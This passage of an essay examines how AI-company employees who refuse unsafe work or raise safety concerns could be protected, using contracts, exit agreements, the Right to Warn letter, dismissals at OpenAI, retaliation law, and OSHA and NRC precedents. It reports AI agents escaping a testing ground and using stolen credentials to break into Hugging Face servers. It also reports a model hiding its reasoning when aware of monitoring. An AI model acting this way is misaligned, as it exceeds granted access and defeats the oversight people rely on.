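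A company could instead write a policy and make it part of the contract. If the contract refers to the policy "as amended from time to time", the company can change the promise without its employees' agreement. Many US handbooks also state that nothing in them is a contract. Weiner was able to sue over a handbook promise in New York, but in Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000) the California Supreme Court let a company end a job-security policy that had no fixed term, provided the company had kept it for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice, and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. An AI company could probably end a protection policy in the same way.

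A collective agreement negotiated by a union is harder to undo because the company can't change it alone while it is in force. In the United States, unions can enforce these agreements through arbitration or the federal courts. In Britain, the agreements are usually not legally binding between the company and the union, but their terms can become part of each employee's contract, which she can enforce. A union can also ask for a protection clause that a new recruit would not dare to ask for herself.

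A published commitment is the easiest promise to make and to withdraw. Google's AI principles once ruled out work on weapons and surveillance, but Google removed those commitments in 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Anthropic calls its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "a living document" and logs the changes. The policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. Revising a framework is sensible when the technology changes so fast, but an employee cannot rely on a promise the company may drop in the next version. In California, if a large developer put a protection clause in its framework, SB 53 would arguably oblige it to comply. But only the attorney general could sue under SB 53, and the company could still remove the clause.

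### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop advanced AI responsibly. When he left, OpenAI offered him an agreement never to criticise it. He refused to sign, although this meant he could lose his vested equity, the share in the company that he had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that this equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and that news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

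On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Departing staff who signed could never criticise OpenAI, even by citing public facts, or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who declined, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders heard so little about the agreements for seven years.

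OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision, although Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI then told former staff it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had signed from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

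By the company's account, Kokotajlo never lost his equity, but he had to make his choice believing that he would. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another AI company could still offer its staff similar terms. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would probably lose. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards. The commission has not announced any action.

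Kokotajlo resigned to keep his freedom to speak, not to refuse a task, but exit papers like these would work just as well against someone who had refused one. Suppose the engineer due to open access to a new model has a good protection clause in his contract. He refuses, and the company fires him. It offers him an exit agreement under which he gives up all claims and keeps $1.7 million of vested equity that he would otherwise lose. If his claim is worth $600,000 and he has an even chance of winning, suing is worth $300,000 to him before legal costs. Signing is worth more than five times as much. He would very likely sign, so no court would apply the protection clause.

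### Equity, confidentiality and arbitration

A company that wanted its protection clause to work would have to promise that nobody's vested equity depends on signing anything when they leave. Even without a clawback, an engineer whose shares vest evenly over four years loses the unvested three-quarters if the company dismisses him after one. A private company can also hurt him by excluding him from the occasional sales at which staff turn shares into cash. The share plan usually grants these powers, so a clause in the employment contract may not affect them unless the company also amends the plan.

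Confidentiality terms could also keep an employee from proving that her refusal was justified. Kokotajlo signed nothing on leaving, but the confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him. A similar agreement could stop the evaluator from showing her own lawyer, or whoever decides the case, the test records she would need, including the version number of the model her team tested. A non-disparagement clause could prevent her from answering in public if the company blamed her dismissal on poor work.

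Many US employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration has no jury, little chance of appeal, and often no published decision. Mehlman might not have won $6.9 million from an arbitrator, and an engineer's private win would do little to reassure colleagues facing the same choice. However, arbitration can be much faster, and a ruling within days would help someone who has refused to work on an imminent release more than a verdict eight years later. The fairest promise would let the employee choose between arbitration and court after the dispute arises.

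### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox article, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which VentureBeat reprinted. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
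2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

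All four of the letter's requests concern criticism and reporting, and none would protect an employee who refuses to do work. If an engineer explained his refusal in writing, the explanation might be covered, but the first request would protect only his vested equity, not his job. The anonymous channel would be of little use to him, because his manager would know who had declined the task. The signatories were trying to get information out, and many of them had already left their companies. A protection clause modeled on the letter would have to add refusal to what it covers.

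OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new safety committee. Google did not respond to reporters.

### What company policies cover now

SB 53 requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, but companies choose most of the other terms in their policies. Of the five policies discussed here, only OpenAI's publicly mentions refusal. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and against anyone "refusing to participate in misconduct".

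The policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct includes breaches of law and "intentional violations" of company policies on AI safety. A safety concern can be almost any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology, and the examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to comply with OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Staff may raise either, but the wording about refusal covers only misconduct. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, she would have a good argument for refusing to sign. Her team tested the wrong version by accident, but once she has explained this, a manager who still wants her signature is intentionally breaking the rules. The engineer who objects to a lawful release that follows the framework could raise a safety concern, but he would apparently still have to open access on Monday.

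The procedure would not help him much either. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, so it might not acknowledge one made on Thursday until the day of the release. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the decision has been properly made. Nothing in the policy pauses the release in the meantime. OpenAI also tells staff that if a decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable, but it is close to what Pollock told Pierce.

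OpenAI defines retaliation fairly broadly, to include reducing someone's responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Ortho could have described Pasquale's criticism of Pierce in those words. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees, but mentions former staff only in an appendix for the European Union.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, but warns that the policy's ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. OpenAI has rewritten the policy once since publishing it. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2024) invited reports of any breach of company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. In the 2026 version, the equivalent entry under misconduct covers only intentional breaches, and other dangers count as safety concerns.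 People who report therefore have more categories to choose from, but a person who refuses to work now has to worry about which one her case falls into.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on retaliation and on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in March 2026. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the whistleblowing policy as a way for people working for the company to report suspected breaches. The evaluator could use it to report the out-of-date test, but the engineer has no breach to report. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but neither is designed for someone who wants to be excused from a task.

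Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI, so outsiders cannot check whether the policies cover framework breaches, refusals or former staff. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". Job applicants might also want to read the policy when deciding whether to join.

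The institute also scores companies out of ten on whether they have made clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic scored 10, having removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. Google's score seems too high given what its staff found in their contracts in late 2026.

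### DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. She then spoke to the press, although her contract barred her from ever criticising the company. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

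Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and researchers began petitioning managers to remove the clause so that they could talk publicly about the risks of AI. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. One employee told the newspaper that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

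A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. In new contracts, the ban now ends when the job does, which suggests that it still applies to current staff. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google had not changed the old contracts when the dispute became public, but was considering amending them by 1 December.

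The staff were right not to settle for the executive's assurance. Executives who say the company won't enforce a clause can change their minds or be replaced, and the clause will still be in the contract. British law gives the staff some help, because the 1998 Act makes an agreement void so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But the Act sets much stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling an employer or a regulator, and a researcher who wants to discuss the general dangers of AI on the radio may well not meet them.

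### A right of moral refusal

DeepMind's London staff have also made the clearest demand for a right to refuse. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists "the right of moral refusal" for certain projects among the staff's demands, along with an independent ethics body. Staff were angry that Google had dropped its commitments on weapons and surveillance. In April 2026 the company had also agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, and more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal.

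In May, 98% of the union's members who voted at DeepMind supported seeking recognition, which would let the union bargain for staff. The vote does not show what non-members in the London office think. DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but agreed to talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly. On 12 November the union and a second one, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles recognition disputes, to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. A union official said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

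Staff told Steinhorn that they want the right to refuse written into a collective agreement, and that the company argues they may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company's argument has some legal basis. When a union wins recognition through the committee, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other subjects only if both sides agree. DeepMind would therefore not have to discuss refusal even if the union won a majority in the ballot. Staff would have to persuade the company, and their best argument is probably that they are hard to replace. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes".

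The organisers mainly want to be able to withdraw from work that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. An agreement limited to such projects would not help an engineer who thinks a consumer product could guide a novice through making a pathogen. To protect that engineer, an agreement would need to cover dangerous releases as well as objectionable customers.

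### The company's objections

An AI company has several reasons to resist a right to refuse, beginning with trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing secrets, and forbids current and former staff to reveal secrets except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology affects national security. This is a fair reason to limit what people publish, but a poor one for making someone work on a release, because secrets become an issue only if the dispute reaches a hearing. Even then, a judge can seal the records or an arbitrator can hold the hearing in private. The California Supreme Court also found a way to protect a client's secrets when it let Rose sue.

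A better objection to protecting refusals is that some would weaken security. If an engineer who disapproves of a model refuses to install a patch that would keep thieves from copying it, everyone is less safe. A company could reasonably exclude patches, shutdowns and other urgent work that reduces a danger. It might also want to restrict the access of an employee who disputes its handling of a model. It can restrict access to that model without cutting the employee's pay or stopping their equity from vesting.

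Some customers may not want a supplier whose staff can refuse work. Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic declined a Pentagon deal of the kind its competitors had signed, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Other companies may fear similar treatment if their engineers stop work on a military project halfway through. They could reduce that risk by asking for volunteers at the start.

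Managers will also worry that an employee could call any tedious task unsafe. The company could require anyone who refuses a task to identify a particular test, safeguard or danger in writing, and to carry on with the rest of her job. It could still dismiss her for bad work, but a dishonest manager would give the same reason to punish her for refusing. To make the promise credible, the company would have to accept the burden of proving that it would have dismissed her even if she had not refused, as California law already requires in whistleblower cases.

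One employee's refusal usually wouldn't block a launch, because the company can give the task to someone else, as Ortho did after Pierce refused. The risk is greater when few people can do the work. If only two employees understand the pathogen test and neither will sign, the launch stops, even if the contract gives them no veto. The company can train deputies in advance, at some expense. If the deputies also refuse because the test really is out of date, rerunning it would probably be quicker than finding someone else to sign.

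## What has happened to AI staff who objected

OpenAI has dismissed several people who had raised concerns about safety, security or a product launch. Each time, it said the dismissal was for another reason, and the person dismissed disputed this. None of these disputes began with a refusal to work on a release, so they aren't evidence of how a company would treat an engineer who refused to open access to a model. But they show how hard it would be for that engineer to prove why he lost his job.

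### The three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had been investigating a serious accident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company.

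The three were also worried about losing the ability to monitor new models. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, so people or other software can check it for signs of bad conduct. After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that this ability is getting worse and that companies should not make changes that weaken it further. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the decline in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on commitments to prevent it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired.

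OpenAI gave a different reason. Its spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the company about the dismissals on 29 October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

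The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages don't show that anyone leaked anything, but they remove the record that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI also had some reason to be nervous, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He says he kept his managers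 informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She says she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

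On 9 October OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no more detail about what the three had done, so the public doesn't know what they disclosed, if anything, or which rule they broke. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to provide this information, and the names of any recipients, by 13 November. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

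Even if the researchers' version is correct, California's two whistleblower statutes may not help them, because neither protects reports to outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research. A company that admitted firing someone for talking too much to an outside safety group might therefore have broken neither law, even if it had invited that group in, as with METR. A clause that protected only refusals would not have helped any of the three researchers.

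### Two earlier dismissals

Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. It said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies.

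Her case is the closest of these to the engineer's, because she objected to a particular launch. But by this account she opposed the decision rather than declining a task. California law would probably have given her objection little protection unless she reasonably believed that the launch broke a law, perhaps one that protects children.

It remains unproved whether she discriminated against anyone and whether OpenAI would have fired her if she had kept quiet about the launch. Answering the first question would not settle the second, because a company can discover real misconduct and punish it only because the employee has become a nuisance. It can also receive a genuine complaint about someone who happens to be arguing against a launch. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, see the case as part of a pattern, but they concede that almost nobody could prove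 it was retaliation.

The other, earlier dismissal was that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems until the company fired him in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign actors. He sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking, because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

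He says the company told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him again, a detail the other cases lack. If he could prove that, he would have answered the hardest question in a retaliation case, which is what the employer would have done without the protected act.

### Proving the real reason

Employers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for an objection, so employees have to prove it from the circumstances. Many US courts follow three steps that the Supreme Court set out for discrimination claims in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). First, the employee shows that she did something the law protects, that the employer then harmed her, and that there is some reason to connect the two. Next, the employer gives a lawful reason for its action. Finally, she has to show that this reason is a pretext. Some statutes, including California's, make the last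 step easier for her, but she needs much the same evidence under any of them.

Timing is usually the first evidence of retaliation. In Clark County School District v. Breeden (2001), the Supreme Court said that an employee who relies on timing alone needs a very short gap. It cited decisions that had found three or four months too long, and held that a gap of 20 months was by itself no evidence of retaliation. The executive's gap of a few weeks would pass this test. The researchers' gap might too, since they had been posting about safety until shortly before they were fired. Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed them two days after its president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

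But the timing in the researchers' case fits OpenAI's account about as well. On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about security concerns over the technique behind Astra. The researchers deny being its source. A company would probably investigate a leak, and an investigation that started in September could easily end with dismissals on 1 October. Breeden also allows an employer to carry on with something it was already planning when the employee complained. The date an investigation began is therefore good evidence for the company if it was before the objection, and for the employee if it was the day after.

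Comparing objectors with other staff is often more revealing. Suppose 20 of a safety team's 40 members have discussed work on a private messaging app, against the rules. Four members object to a release. The company checks only the objectors' phones, finds that two of them used the app, and fires both for breaking the rule. They did break it, but so did 18 colleagues who kept their jobs, which suggests that the rule was not the real reason. However, only the company knows about the 18. A fired employee usually has to sue before she can demand such records, and the company will say that her messages were worse.

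Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for the three researchers. It would help to know how many other employees used disappearing messages with outside experts, and whether the company looked at those employees' phones. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If they are right that other employees did the same with their managers' approval, that would be their best evidence.

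Records made at the time are more persuasive than later memories. Wang could point to her request to the IT department and her message telling the executive about the email, both of which should be dated. Korbak has weaker evidence because, by his account, the company gave him its reason only in conversation. An employee in his position can send a short email the same day, summarizing what the manager said and asking for corrections. Copying confidential files to prove the case, however, would give the company a second, stronger reason to dismiss the employee.

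Inconsistent explanations also help an employee, because an employer who gave the true reason would not need to change it. OpenAI's public statements of 1 and 9 October are consistent with each other, as both concern the handling of sensitive information, but they conflict with what the researchers say they were told in private. When OpenAI explained the firings to Fortune, it did not link them to METR, while Korbak says the reason he was given was his contact with METR. A jury that believed him could conclude that the company had changed its story. It could also decide that both explanations describe the same reason, if the company thought he had told METR more than he should have.

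### When there is a second reason

An employee who shows that her objection counted against her can still lose if the company would have made the same decision for another reason. In the leading US case, Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), a schoolteacher named Fred Doyle had phoned a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. The school board then decided not to renew his contract, citing the call and some obscene gestures he had made to two pupils. The lower courts ordered the board to take him back because the call, which was protected speech, had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court held that the board must have the chance to show that it would have let him go anyway, and the board eventually won.

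The reasoning is fair, since calling a radio station shouldn't make a bad teacher impossible to dismiss. But it rewards employers that look for a second reason to dismiss someone. People who work on AI safety handle secrets every day, talk to outside evaluators and often work under rules that are still being written. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Few people could do such work for a year without breaking some rule, at least on a strict reading, so a company that looks hard enough can nearly always find a violation.

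An accusation of misconduct towards a colleague is harder still to answer. In Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall (1998), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a manager fired over complaints of sexual harassment. He argued that the company had agreed to dismiss him only for good cause. The court held that the jury should decide whether the company had reached an honest and reasonable conclusion after a proper investigation, not whether he had harassed anyone. An executive accused of discrimination could therefore lose a claim for breach of such a contract even if innocent.

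Cotran was not a retaliation case, and whistleblower statutes set a different test. But the ruling matters to anyone who relies on a contract. If an AI company promises to dismiss people only for good cause, it can keep that promise and still fire someone for misconduct it honestly but mistakenly believes happened.

### Whether objections change a release

Warnings from OpenAI staff seem to have had little effect before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the employees' concern was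 justified, although catching an incident in a replay is easier than catching it as it happens.

According to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), when OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of being monitored. People at the company clearly knew about the problem, since Korbak was working on its cause. It isn't clear whether any of them asked for a delay, so the launch is weak evidence that OpenAI overrode an objection. It does show that OpenAI released a model despite a known and disclosed safety problem.

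By the end of October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. By then the company had faced a public break-in, an outside audit, months of bad press and two letters from members of Congress. Staff concerns may have contributed to the pause, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures. Constantin reports that the Democrats want the pause to continue until independent oversight exists.

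Refusing to run any test without a working monitor might have worked better than the two employees' warnings. An executive can ignore a warning without consequence, but somebody has to deal with a refusal that day. The company could probably have found other people to run the tests, but the delay might have been worse for it than setting up the monitor.

A written refusal also makes it harder for managers to leave out what they knew. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to their earlier letter omitted the two employees' warnings. A company could omit a refusal too, but it would then have to explain who took over the work and why. This is conjecture, because none of these cases tested it.

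### How afraid staff are

Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned those colleagues that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. The three know the company well, but they are parties to the dispute and were not there to see how people behaved after the dismissals.

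All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, compared with two of the other nine signatories. This is what one would expect if current employees feared for their jobs, but 13 people who chose to sign a protest letter are a tiny and unusual sample. The letter also appeared before OpenAI published its current policy against retaliation, so the figures may be out of date.

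Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That number suggests more confidence among staff, but signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, because a company can hardly dismiss 394 people at once. Someone who declines to sign off a test doesn't have that protection. The petition also can't show whether the October dismissals frightened anyone, since people had signed it before the letter described it, and perhaps well before the dismissals.

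The number of dismissals doesn't show whether objecting makes dismissal more likely either. Over two and a half years, one company fired five people who had raised concerns (Aschenbrenner, the executive and the three researchers), but the risk can't be calculated without knowing how many others raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. If 500 people objected, the risk would be 1%, which might be no higher than for other staff, but if 20 objected, it would be 25%. An anonymous survey at several companies could help estimate the risk, provided it covered people who had never objected as well as those who had, and included a question about their reasons. Fear also depends on how much people could lose, so an engineer with a large unvested shareholding might reasonably keep quiet even at a risk of 1%.

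### Leaving or staying

Some people who objected resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

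The Center for AI Safety reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation. A refusal to do the work would probably have gone unnoticed outside the company unless Coxon had also talked about it. Staff can also be heard without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. Staff have less reason to leave a company that lets them speak like this.

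Resignations seem to have less effect on any particular release. Coxon and Robinson objected to their companies' general behavior, and neither departure shows that resigning can stop a launch. Robinson's old job is the closest to the evaluator's, because an out-of-date test would appear in the safety report. While he held that job, he could have refused to include a result he knew was wrong, and someone would have had to overrule him. After he left, OpenAI could choose a less strict successor.

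On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged everyone in this position to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that safety staff's skill and good name help a company release models they consider dangerous. If they have warned their managers and nothing has changed, staying may only make the company look more careful than it is. Korbak and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice in their letter, published the same day. They had more reason than most to be bitter, but they urged former colleagues "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

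Which advice is better depends partly on how many people follow it. Suppose ten people at a company are qualified to sign off the pathogen test, and four of them would refuse if it was out of date. If the company picks one at random, there is a 40% chance that the first person it asks will refuse. If those four resign, the chance falls to zero. If all ten resign, the company has to stop, at least until it hires someone who can sign. Bengio's advice could therefore work very well if nearly everyone took it, but make releases less safe if only the most careful people did. The second outcome seems more likely, because the people who care most about safety are most likely to listen to him.

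The effect on the colleagues who remain is harder to judge. A well-known resignation can encourage them to speak, as Hubinger's remarks after Coxon left perhaps suggest, but it also takes away an ally. Someone who refuses and keeps her job shows the rest of the team that it can be done, and she can refuse again at the next release. If the company fires her, they learn that refusing can get them fired.

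That gives an employee without protection a reason to resign rather than stay and refuse the work. Resigning lets her choose the date and give her own reasons. If she refuses, she may lose her job within a week anyway, and she may then have to answer a public accusation of misconduct, as the three researchers did, before she can look for another job.

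## How to write a protection clause, with a worked refusal

An employee who can refuse a task and keep her job has less reason to resign. To protect her, a clause must specify who may refuse and on what grounds, who judges the dispute and how fast, and what the company owes her if it breaks its promise. Railways, hospitals and the US nuclear regulator have already answered most of these questions, and a drafter can borrow their answers.

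### Refusing dangerous work

US law gives most employees a narrow right to refuse work that could kill them. According to OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, guidance from the federal workplace safety agency, four conditions apply:

1. The employee has asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so.
2. She genuinely believes that the danger is imminent.
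3. The risk of death or serious injury is real enough that a reasonable person would recognise it.
4. There is no time to get an official inspection.

She should ask for other work, tell the employer that she won't do the task until the hazard is gone, and stay at the worksite unless the employer orders her to leave. If the employer retaliates, she has 30 days to complain.

She doesn't have to be right about the danger, because the regulation's test is what a reasonable person would conclude "under the circumstances then confronting the employee" (reproduced in U.S. Department of Labor, 2016). An archived version of OSHA's guidance *Imminent Danger* adds that a refusal can't be "a disguised attempt to harass your employer or disrupt business".

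The appliance maker Whirlpool challenged this regulation. In 1974, two maintenance workers at its factory in Marion, Ohio, refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay, and they received written reprimands. The U.S. Court of Appeals upheld what it called a "carefully circumscribed regulation". The Supreme Court agreed in 1980, but noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do. A clause for AI staff should therefore cover pay explicitly.

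This general right covers danger to the worker herself, whereas an AI model mostly endangers strangers. Some transport laws go further. Truck drivers and seamen may refuse work that they reasonably fear will seriously injure members of the public, according to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*. The railway statute, reprinted in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, protects employees responsible for inspection or repair who refuse "to authorize the use of" equipment or track they believe is hazardous. Their refusal is very close to an evaluator's refusal to sign off on a release. But the danger must again be imminent, which is hard to show for many AI releases. The statute also protects employees who refuse to break railway safety law, even when no danger is imminent.

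Britain's danger rule also requires the danger to be imminent, but it does not prescribe a form of notice. A tribunal judges the employee's steps by what he knew and what advice he could get at the time. The employer has a defence if those steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed him for them.

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for staff who disagree with its decisions. One, called non-concurrence, lets an employee withhold her approval from a draft document that needs it (NRC, 2020). She normally discusses the problem informally first, then notifies her supervisor and the person due to sign the document, and submits a form within about five business days. A senior manager above the signer reviews the outcome. The agency cannot issue the document until the process is complete, and managers may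 not hold her responsible for the delay.

Once the agency has taken a position, staff can submit a differing professional opinion. Under the directive NRC (2023), the timetable was:

- 10 business days to screen the submission
- 10 to try to settle it informally
- 10 to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the objector may supply
- 75 for the panel to report
- 30 for a senior manager to decide

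That makes 135 business days, or more than six months, and an appeal could take another 77. The manager does not have to follow the panel's report. The objector must still carry out any tasks that follow from the decision, so the procedure protects employees who voice disagreement but not those who refuse to do the work.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for these opinions to 11 to 21 business days, and for non-concurrence to 11 to 15. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and that the staff who review it work on nothing else. Two trials of the faster non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, which might reassure an AI company that fears a large number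 of refusals.

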